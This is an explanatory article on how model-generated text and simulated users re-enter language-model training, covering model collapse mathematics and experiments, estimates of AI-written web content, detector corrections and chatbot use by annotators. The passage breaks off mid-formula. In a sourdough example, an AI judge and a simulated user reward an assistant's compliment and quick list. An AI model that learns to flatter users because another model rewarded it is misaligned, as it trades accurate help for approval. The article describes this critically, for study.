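# Training language models on generated text and simulated users: how the loops distort models and how to test for it

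## Where model output re-enters training

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers build one by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People wrote most of the text used to train early models, but that began to change after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Web pages now contain text written by chatbots, and developers also use models to generate training text on purpose. Models also do some of the work, once done by people, of talking to the model being trained and grading its answers.

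Each of these practices uses one model's output to build another. If the second model's output is then used to build a third, the practice becomes a loop, and errors can build up from round to round. The best-known worry is model collapse, in which models lose rare material first and most of their variety later. A separate worry is that an assistant can pick up habits, such as flattery, because another model rewarded them.

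### How developers make an assistant

Few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI and its university partners do so for their Olmo 3 family of models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training. The models are small by commercial standards, but their training stages follow the usual order.

Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3, from web pages, academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics and Wikipedia. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Many developers then add a shorter stage, midtraining, on text they pick to strengthen particular skills. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on maths, code and question answering.

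In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the base model learns to behave like an assistant by imitating good responses to example prompts. The Olmo 3 recipe has about 2.1 million of these prompt-response pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the recipe.

Imitation does not show a model which of two passable answers is better, so developers also collect preference data: a prompt, two answers, and a verdict on which one wins. The classic method uses these verdicts to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. Training sets the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

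$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and when the gap is wide, the higher-scoring one is almost certain to be. This stage produces a grader, which the next stage needs. Some recipes do without a grader. For example, the Olmo 3 team used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the assistant directly from the pairs, and had about 150,000 pairs.

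Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. The developer supplies prompts without example answers, and the assistant writes its own attempts, called rollouts. Each rollout is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the scores come from people's preferences, usually through a reward model, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a problem has a checkable solution, a program can score the rollouts instead.

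People do a lot of paid work in this process. Nieman Lab describes Outlier, a platform of the data company Scale AI, where remote workers label training data, draft test prompts and grade answers for accuracy and grammar. Other workers write the examples themselves. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes job advertisements seeking "detailed top-tier original content" and people to check the accuracy and flow of chatbot responses.

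### The points of re-entry

Model output gets back into this process in at least six places.

- Scraped web pages. People post chatbot text online and crawlers collect it along with everything else. The dates matter here. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia ends in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, but one of its web crawls ran from September 2024 to June 2025. No reliable test separates the machine-written pages from the rest.
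- Text that developers generate on purpose. Sources that the Olmo 3 team marks as synthetic supply about 57 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens. The label is broad: 5 billion of those come from Flan, a collection that its makers built by putting benchmark questions into templates. Without Flan the share is still above half.
- Reused rollouts. A developer samples several answers from a model, keeps the best, and adds them to the fine-tuning data, or pairs them with worse ones as preference data.
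- A model that plays the user. In their survey of models that predict how an agent's surroundings will respond, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, count a user's next reply among the things such a model can supply during training.
- A model that acts as judge. Yunzhen Feng, a researcher at New York University, told Communications of the ACM about experiments in which a language model rates its own output and the low-scoring text goes. Ratings from several other models can improve the selection.
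- Human annotators who use chatbots. A company pays for a person's answer or verdict and gets a model's.

Much of the text in the second group comes from other companies' models. The Olmo 3 team made one set of worked reasoning by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write solutions, then keeping those whose answers a Python program confirmed. The same mix contains reasoning from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ.

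Model output also influences training by a less obvious route, the filter that selects web pages for quality. The Olmo 3 team trained a small classifier to recognise quality, and Ettinger and colleagues list the examples it learned from. The sources included human explanations from Reddit, dialogues that ChatGPT wrote (UltraChat), and real people's conversations with ChatGPT (WildChat). The classifier's score determines how often a page appears in the training data. In one illustration, the filter drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. A human-written page that resembles a chatbot exchange should therefore be more likely to be kept and repeated.

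### Annotators who use chatbots

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. Contractors on one project rate and critique ChatGPT's responses, partly to make them less sycophantic. Reviewers check the contractors' work for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They may not use automatic AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught among thousands, which shows that model output can re-enter training through contractors' work but not how often it does.

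*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct measurement so far. It covers 408 workers on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. All of them used ChatGPT at least weekly and donated their chat histories and work records. A language model matched the two by time and content to find submissions in which ChatGPT had supplied or materially shaped a response. On a check of 100 submissions, its labels agreed fairly well with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

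Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but assistance appeared in only 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Twenty-one people produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate falls to 0.4%. In 55% of assisted submissions, AI supplied content for a subjective response, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, which is a bigger concern for anyone collecting preference data. Paying customers approved 99.6% of the assisted work, including all 60 submissions with a recorded payment decision from studies whose instructions banned AI.

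That 1% is far below earlier estimates. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at around 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that rate. Model use also varies by platform. In surveys of 250 people in the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found signs of it in under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

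These results are compatible, since summarising a text is the sort of chore people hand to a chatbot and most tasks in research studies are not. The 1% is therefore a poor guide to annotation for AI companies. Writing a critique of a long answer seems more like summarising than ticking a box, so the rate of chatbot use there could well be higher. Sehgal and colleagues also saw only ChatGPT use, while three quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month.

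Some of this material reaches training sets, or at least could. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for free-text answers. Training models was a goal for 38 of them. Forty-four had found machine-written answers, and six of those 44 reported leaving such answers in the data without special treatment.

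### The data loop and the feedback loop

Model output re-enters training through two loops. In the data loop, later models learn to imitate model-generated text, including scraped pages, text generated for training, and reused rollouts. In the feedback loop, a model serves as a simulated user in the assistant's training conversations or as an AI judge that rewards its responses. Annotators who use chatbots can contribute to either loop, depending on whether they write answers or rate them.

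Suppose a baker asks a chatbot why a sourdough loaf came out dense. The chatbot lists five common causes but omits a rare one, heavily chlorinated tap water. The baker pastes the list into a blog post, a crawler collects the post, a quality filter scores it highly, and it enters the next model's pretraining data. That model becomes slightly more likely to give the same five causes in the same wording, and it learns nothing about tap water from the post. The effect of one post is negligible, but it could become significant across a million similar ones.

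The same answer can also be reinforced in a reinforcement learning run. A second model, instructed to act as a home baker, asks the question, and the assistant responds with the compliment and the list. The simulated baker replies that the problem is solved, although nobody has baked a loaf, and an AI judge gives the rollout nine points out of ten. The judge gives six to another rollout, in which the assistant began by asking about the water. The algorithm then makes the compliment and the quick list more common because a model scored them higher, even though the assistant had no text to copy.

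The loops can also combine. If the developer saves the nine-point rollout as a fine-tuning example, the judge's preferences become part of a model's training data. Simia, one of the systems in the survey by Li and colleagues, goes further by having a single model play the user, the assistant and the software around them. From a handful of real examples, it generated more than 90,000 artificial steps of interaction.

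The two loops also run at different speeds. The data loop through the web repeats about once per model release, because text has to be published, collected and trained on. The feedback loop repeats many times within one training run, as the assistant keeps adjusting to the same judge.

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, which they call distillation. A single round of distillation is not a loop, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes it from degradation over many rounds. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, drew the same distinction in *Communications of the ACM*, saying that collapse requires several steps, each depending on the output of the one before.

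### A formula for the mix

For the data loop there is a compact description, which comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Call the original human data $p_0$ and the data of generation $i$ $p_i$. A developer trains a model on $p_i$, and that model produces text with the distribution $p_{\theta_{i+1}}$. The next dataset is then a mixture:

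$$p_{i+1} = \alpha\, p_{\theta_{i+1}} + \beta\, p_i + \gamma\, p_0, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

Alpha (α) is the share from the newest model, beta (β) the share from the previous dataset and gamma (γ) the share from the original human data. All three can change from one generation to the next. In the harshest case, α is 1 and each model learns only from its predecessor. The paper's theory assumes this case. The article first printed the condition as α = γ = 0, which would mean no new model text, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) changed it to β = γ = 0. Xie and Hu's review uses a simpler version with only human data and model data, which amounts to setting β to zero.

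β, the share taken from the previous dataset, is easy to misread because that dataset is itself a blend of human and generated text. Suppose α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, starting from purely human text. The first mixed dataset is 60% human. The second takes half its text from the first and a tenth from the original human text, so it is 0.5 × 60% + 10% = 40% human. The third is 30% human, and the share approaches γ/(α + γ), or 20%. If γ is zero and α is fixed above zero, the human share shrinks towards zero, however large β is.

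The formula also covers the two data regimes that researchers compare most often. Under "replace", each generation's data displace the old data, as when alpha is 1. Under "accumulate", developers add each generation's data to the existing data. If every batch is the same size, the human share of the dataset falls from all to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, but all the human text stays in the dataset. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford told Communications of the ACM that scraping the web works more like accumulation.

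The formula leaves out the feedback loop. In the sourdough example, the judge contributed no text, so its alpha is zero, but it still changed the assistant.

### Why loops are harder to study than single runs

Testing how one ingredient affects a single training run is straightforward, because developers can change it, train again and compare the results. The Olmo 3 team did this constantly. To judge a candidate source, they trained briefly on 5 billion tokens of it plus 5 billion of web text, and compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In similar comparisons against a baseline of maths and code, adding one set of reasoning from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini raised the score on a maths benchmark by about 14 points. These tests measure the text's effect on Olmo 3, but not its effect on a model that learns from Olmo 3's text, or on the model after that.

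Testing this requires training every model in the chain, so the compute needed grows with each one added. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, rather than repeatedly training even a moderately large one from scratch. The language experiments still took weeks.

Outside the laboratory, the chain also runs through several developers. An odd reasoning habit in GPT-4.1 would come from OpenAI's training data and choices, but it could also appear in a model from the Allen Institute, or in one that a third developer builds from the institute's public datasets. The institute recorded which models it used, but a web page has no such record. Diyi Yang, a language researcher at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that research on how collapse affects diversity is scarce partly because the training dynamics and intermediate versions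 of big models are mostly not public.

Most theoretical work has studied a model trained on its own output, rather than on the output of other models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites one earlier paper in which a model learned from other models' data, and that paper did not examine the long-term effects of several models interacting. In the same magazine article, Gal advised companies to avoid training on synthetic data they had generated themselves, but a company that follows this advice can still train on data generated by others' models.

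## How much machine-written text is on the web

In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They based this estimate on a sample of 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that scans the public web about once a month. Developers draw heavily on this archive for training data. More than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from it, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025).

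The share of machine-written text on the web was near zero before 2022. Its growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year between January 2025 and August 2026.

Machine-written text is more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how well linked those sites are. The machine-written share was 11.6% in the top tier, a few hundred domains including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the bottom tier, which holds 90% of domains. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, account for 79% of the increase in machine-written text since December 2021.

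The share was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov. It was 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. Pages of 300 words or more had about twice the share of shorter ones.

These figures cover only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up 58% of what Common Crawl captured. The archive also lacks pages behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block crawlers, so many of the big social media platforms are missing.

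### Why other estimates differ

Figures from other studies range from 10% to about 50%. At the low end, the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Among the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed such signs.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found about 35%, for English-language sites that the Internet Archive first saved in the first half of 2025. Axios reported in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) that the marketing firm Graphite examined 55,400 English articles and found that about half of the new ones were mainly AI-written.

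| Study | Pages counted | Languages | Detector output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | All | Corrected for errors | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, July 2026 | English | Raw | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages published since ChatGPT | English | Raw | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived sites, first half of 2025 | English | Raw | 35% |
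| Graphite, via Axios | New articles and listicles, since early 2025 | English | Three detectors combined | About half |

Much of the spread between estimates comes from the age of the pages. A snapshot of the whole web includes pages that people wrote years before ChatGPT existed, while a sample of new pages does not. The machine-written share of the whole web therefore trails the share among new pages, and can keep rising after the share among new pages has levelled off. Suppose 24% of a snapshot is machine-written, and new pages replace a tenth of it. If half of the new pages are machine-written, the share rises to about 27%, even though AI's share of new writing has not changed.

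Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth over the same period. These findings may be partly compatible, because a flat share of new pages can keep the total rising, but that does not explain why the rise sped up. People may be publishing more pages overall, or AI may be spreading in material that Graphite left out, such as business pages, since it counted only articles and listicles.

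The 35% figure for dated pages calls for some caution because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these pages are not a random subset. If blogs and news sites are more likely than shops or clubs to date their pages, the figure mostly describes blogs and news sites. It matches the 35% from Dolezal and colleagues, which is encouraging, but the match is partly a coincidence because the two samples are a year apart and cover different kinds of pages.

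The languages sampled make the gap between the two Common Crawl studies harder to explain. Pew sampled only English pages, which should have raised its figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more machine-written text in English than in other languages. The fair comparison is between English pages, where Pew's figure is 10% and Visokay and colleagues' is 32.8%, even though both teams used the same detector.

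The choice of pages explains a good part of this. Pew had no minimum text length, so its sample probably includes many pages with little on them besides menus and short notices. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if, like Pew, they counted every capture and did not isolate the main text. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% falls below it. Pew may also have used a stricter cut-off, since it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022.

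### How researchers correct a detector's errors

Both teams used Open Pangram, a small language model trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Other detectors, such as Binoculars, need no labelled examples. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, on the assumption that machine-written text is more predictable.

Every detector misses some machine-written pages and flags some human ones. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that it flags, and specificity is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves alone. If *p* is the true share of machine-written pages, the flagged share is

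$$\text{flagged share} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - p) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *p* gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a detector flags 15% of pages as machine-written, with a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.60. The true share of machine-written pages is (0.15 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.58, or about 22%. A sample of 10,000 pages would then contain about 2,240 machine-written pages, of which the detector would catch 1,345. It would also wrongly flag 155 of the 7,760 human-written pages, for a total of 1,500 flagged pages.

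The result depends heavily on the error rates. If the specificity were 0.955 instead, the same 15% would imply a true share of 19%. If the sensitivity were only 0.363, the value Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on non-English text, it would imply 38%.

Correcting Pew's 10% in this way raises it only to about 13%, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.72, roughly what Open Pangram achieved on one English benchmark. Most of the gap between the two studies must therefore come from something else.

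Some researchers correct a detector's results only for false alarms. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set the detector GPTZero to flag at most 1% of articles from before March 2022. It then flagged 156 of 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024, or 5.36%. They subtract the 1% and report 4.36%. This is a lower bound because it leaves out machine-written articles that the detector missed.

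Visokay and colleagues needed pages of known origin to correct both kinds of error. They measured specificity on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a false alarm. They had set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of human benchmark text, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones, apparently because site templates triggered it.

They measured the detector's sensitivity on collections of text already labelled as AI-generated. They left out examples that resembled the detector's training data, on which it did unrealistically well. Including them would have raised its measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 0.725 to 0.899 and lowered the estimated share of machine-written pages by roughly a fifth.

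Their statistical model estimates error rates and the true share of machine-written text together for each group of pages, then weights the groups by size. The overall estimate is 23.6%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. No recent page comes with proof of who wrote it, so a rise in flags could mean more machine-written text or more false alarms. The model assumes that the detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. Fifteen versions with this assumption and a trend over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no change in error rates gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot where specificity could drift gradually, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift the team allowed.

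The estimate also relies mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. The team ran Binoculars on English pages as a check, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, and they concluded that it was nearly uninformative on web pages. The growth in machine-written text and the ranking of site types held up in every version of the estimate with a single change in error rates, so they are more reliable than the exact level.

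The 24% probably includes pages that people wrote and a language model then lightly corrected. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 4, the commercial version of the detector, on essays of this kind, and it flagged 54.6% of them. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1's documentation puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. If the open version has the same weakness, that adds to the doubts about non-English pages.

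### From web pages to training text

A page in Common Crawl may never reach a model, because developers extract the main text, remove duplicates and apply filters. According to *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), the most common filters discard whole documents that fail simple rules, which is quick but loses a lot of good text.

Such filters work well on obvious junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a test with pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of nonsense generated by a simple word-chaining program, not a language model. A reconstruction of the filters behind FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, let through 3.0% of the maze pages. A search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb itself found one maze page, which the language filter had accepted as English with 98.5% confidence.

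Chatbot text is much harder to filter out because it is fluent and tidy, with few of the flaws that filtering rules detect. Deduplication is unlikely to help much either, since it removes only copies and near-copies, and a chatbot can give many people the same advice in different words.

Quality classifiers trained partly on ChatGPT dialogues, as Olmo 3's was, could even increase the share of machine-written text. *Gaperon* (2025) tested a similar effect with benchmark questions. It mixed 35 documents containing them into 99,965 web documents, ranked them all with four quality classifiers, and concluded that a classifier's training can strongly influence how much benchmark material gets through. The mechanism would be similar for chatbot text, but the same result can't be assumed without testing.

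Machine-written text has reached training corpora. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a detector on a million FineWeb documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI-generated. But they kept only long English documents in eight formats and dropped those with mixed authorship, so the sample can't be used to estimate how much of FineWeb is machine-written. A later section covers tests for whether a whole corpus is contaminated.

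Machine-written text should make up a small share of older corpora. FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb, pools 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). In early 2024 the share was only 7% even among .com pages, the category with the most machine-written text. If a tenth of a corpus dated from after ChatGPT's release and 7% of that tenth were machine-written, the share in the whole corpus would be 0.7%. For a developer who trained only on snapshots from 2026, it would be closer to 24%.

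Developers also count tokens, while the web studies count pages. Long pages are more often machine-written, so the machine-written share is higher by tokens than by pages. Favoring well-linked sites would lower that share. Books, code and academic papers further reduce the web's share of the training data, though some of that material may be machine-written too.

The share of machine-written text in training data can depend as much on the filters as on the web itself. If 24% of crawled pages are machine-written, a filter that keeps them at twice the rate of human pages raises their share to 39%, while one that keeps them at half the rate lowers it to 14%.

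## Why repeated training on generated text loses rare events

A model trained on another model's text can learn only what that text contains. Shumailov and colleagues based their general account of model collapse, published in *Nature* in July 2024, on this point.

Shumailov and colleagues call the initial loss of rare cases, or tails, early model collapse. In late model collapse, a model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. For the supplement to their paper, they fitted a simple statistical model to two clusters of points, drew 1,000 new points from the fit, fitted the model to those, and kept repeating the process. The first fit was nearly perfect. By round 50 the model no longer matched the shape of the data, and by round 2,000 it had almost no spread.

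Researchers define the term in at least eight ways, according to Ott (2025) in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. Ott uses two of these definitions: error that grows without limit, and variance that shrinks to zero.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations. The main one is statistical. A model generates a finite amount of text, so some of what it could have generated never appears. This error would vanish if the sample were infinite.

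Another error comes from limited expressiveness: some models can't represent the data no matter how much of it they train on. If the data form two humps and the model can only fit one bell curve, the curve will peak in the gap between the humps, where there is little data. Without other errors, this one occurs only in the first generation, because the next model trains on data from a single bell curve, which it can match perfectly.

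The last is imperfect learning. Training methods have biases that would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. The supplement gives an example with infinite samples, where each round of fitting favors simpler curves. The fitted distribution still gets sparser with every generation, so finite sampling isn't the only cause of collapse.

The three errors can also interact. For example, a more flexible model may correct for noise in its sample, or it may learn the noise and pass it on to the next model.

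### How a rare answer disappears

The statistical error is the easiest to calculate. Return to the baker with the dense sourdough loaf, and suppose a model mentions chlorinated tap water in one of every 1,000 answers. It writes 1,000 answers, and these are the only training data for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions tap water is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

In that case the second model has no example of the tap water answer to learn from. If it copies the frequencies in its data exactly, it gives tap water a probability of zero, and so does every later model. The answer can't return unless someone adds text from outside the loop.

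There is also a 37% chance of exactly one mention and a 26% chance of two or more, in which case the second model mentions tap water too often. On average the frequency stays at one in 1,000. It can drift up and come back down, but if it reaches zero it stays there.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a word survives in such a loop. If it occurs λ times in the original data, its chance of surviving *k* rounds is approximately

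$$P(\text{survives } k \text{ rounds}) \approx 1 - e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

The number $g_k$ falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, so a word that is ten times as common lasts about ten times as long. The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Occurrences at the start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
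| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that fairly common words may take a very large number of rounds to disappear from a loop. Rare events are still at risk. The risk depends on how many times something occurs, so a bigger dataset protects a fact only if the fact appears in it more often. If each generation writes another trillion words, something that occurs once in a trillion words is about as likely to be lost as the tap water answer.

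The loss is also hard to detect afterwards. Shumailov and colleagues compare two distributions, one with much fatter tails than the other. Once resampling has cut off everything too rare to appear, the later data look the same whichever distribution the chain started from.

If the loop runs forever, only one answer eventually remains. Each answer's chance of being that one equals its original share, so tap water, which started with a share of 1 in 1,000, has a 99.9% chance of disappearing.

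Unlike the model in this example, real language models never give a phrase a probability of exactly zero, so a lost answer could turn up again by chance. But nothing in the training data would lead the model to produce it at the right rate.

### Why the typical spread shrinks when the average does not

The second example concerns variety as a whole. The parameters of a Gaussian, or bell curve, are its mean and its variance, which measures spread. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a Gaussian, calculate their mean and variance, and use those as the parameters of a new Gaussian. We then draw 100 numbers from the new one, and repeat.

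With the standard unbiased formula for the variance, each generation multiplies it by a random factor:

$$\sigma^2_{k+1} = \sigma^2_k \times R_k, \qquad R_k \sim \frac{\chi^2_{99}}{99}$$

Here $\chi^2_{99}$ is a chi-squared variable with 99 degrees of freedom. Its mean is 99, so the factor $R_k$ averages exactly 1. The expected variance after 100 generations therefore equals the starting variance, but the typical variance is only about a third of that.

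Both are true because gains and losses of the same percentage don't cancel when they multiply. If the variance falls by half and then rises by half, it ends at 75% of where it began. The logarithm of $R_k$ shows the effect precisely, since it averages about −1/99 per generation. After 100 generations the middle outcome is

$$e^{-100/99} \approx 0.36$$

times the original variance. A minority of chains make up the difference. About a quarter finish with more variance than they started with, and roughly one in 100 finishes with over ten times as much. Those few are enough to hold the average at its starting value.

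Ott proves that with a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero in the long run with probability 1, even though its expected value never changes. To prevent that, the sample size has to grow quickly from one generation to the next, for example with the square of the generation number.

The mean also drifts, because each sample's average is slightly off. After 100 generations of 100 samples each, the expected squared drift equals the original variance. Data pooled from many chains at that point would have twice the original variance because the chains' means have moved apart, even though a typical chain has narrowed.

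In the main theorem of the *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit, and they describe later generations as diverging arbitrarily far from it. Ott shows that this is true of the average over many chains, but in any one chain the distance almost surely settles at a finite value, because the steps get smaller as the variance shrinks. The chain still ends in the wrong place with no variety left, so it has collapsed by only one of Ott's two definitions.

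The theory also implies that larger samples slow collapse. Suresh and colleagues find that the time it takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million samples per generation instead of 100, the same fall to a third would take about a million generations, more than any developer will train in sequence. So if language models degrade within ten generations, this kind of sampling error is probably not the only cause.

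### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. For every block, they had the fine-tuned model write the next 64 tokens. This gave them a dataset the same size as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran each version of the experiment five times with different random seeds.

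They measured the results by perplexity on the original Wikipedia test text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text of *N* tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/34 would have a perplexity of 34. Lower perplexity is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34.

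In one version, the team kept none of the original data after the first generation and trained for five epochs, or passes through the data. The paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These figures make more sense as increases over the 34 scored by the model trained on real text, because a score of 20 to 28 would be an improvement. The later models would then score about 54 to 62, which roughly fits the paper's plot, whose scale runs from 35 to 60. *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*, a summary of the research, gives the ninth generation's score as 53.

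In the other version, each generation trained for ten epochs on data that included a random 10% of the original data. Performance fell only slightly. The real data probably helped, but the number of epochs also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the real data.

Even the worst of these scores is far better than the model's score of 115 before fine-tuning. Shumailov and colleagues say that models can learn some of the task from generated text.

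The researchers also used the first model, which was trained on real text, to score the text that later models generated. Over the generations, the first model assigned high probability to a growing share of the text, which is the narrowing that the theory predicts. There was also a growing tail of text that the first model would almost never have produced. This tail consisted of new mistakes unrelated to the rare cases in the original data.

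The paper's best-known example starts from a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continues it with a paragraph on revival architecture that already contradicts itself about the date of a church. By generation 5, the continuation is a list of languages. At generation 7, shown in the supplement, it is an invented newspaper interview that reads quite naturally, and by generation 9 it is a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The decline isn't steady, and this is only one prompt.

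### What limits the result

The model was very small. The team writes that larger models would also collapse, but they did not test any. They also used the model that performed best on real validation text as the base for later generations, which may have made the collapse milder.

The way they generated text matters more. They used five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the best-scoring one at the end. The rare-event and Gaussian calculations assume random sampling, which preserves each frequency on average, but beam search doesn't preserve them. If a model gives one wording a 70% chance and another 30%, random sampling uses the second about three times in ten, while beam search may never use it. The next model would then learn to give the second wording almost no probability, after only one generation and with any number of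 samples.

Because the models repeated themselves a lot, the team reran the experiment with a penalty on repetition. The later models did even worse, with about twice the original perplexity, so repetition alone is unlikely to have caused the decline. But the rerun doesn't rule out beam search as a cause, because the penalty added its own distortion by pushing the models into awkward continuations. A rerun with ordinary random sampling would have been a better test.

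Each model also learned from everything its predecessor had written, whereas developers usually filter generated text for quality before they train on it.

Schaeffer objects more broadly, in *Comments on Shumailov et al*, that the *Nature* experiments discard all or 90% of the data in every generation and keep the dataset the same size. In practice, training sets have grown. Those of Meta's Llama models went from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. Schaeffer concludes that collapse isn't a significant threat under current practice. Schaeffer also co-wrote a competing paper, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), which studies accumulating data, but the description of the *Nature* experiments is accurate.

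The mathematics correctly shows that a closed loop with a fixed sample size must eventually collapse, but according to the supplement, the time this takes can't be calculated without knowing how the model is fitted. In the language experiment, one small model degraded quickly, and beam search could account for much of that speed.

### When the random numbers repeat

Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that using a fixed seed for random sampling can make a model collapse within three generations. A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random numbers, and the same seed produces the same sequence every time. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results.

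The cause lies in how vLLM, a program for running language models, chooses each token. It draws a random number *x* for every token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability *p* by *x*, and picks the token with the highest result. A token with a very small *x* has a lucky draw. Its chance of winning, averaged over the draws of the other tokens, is

$$P(\text{wins}) = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

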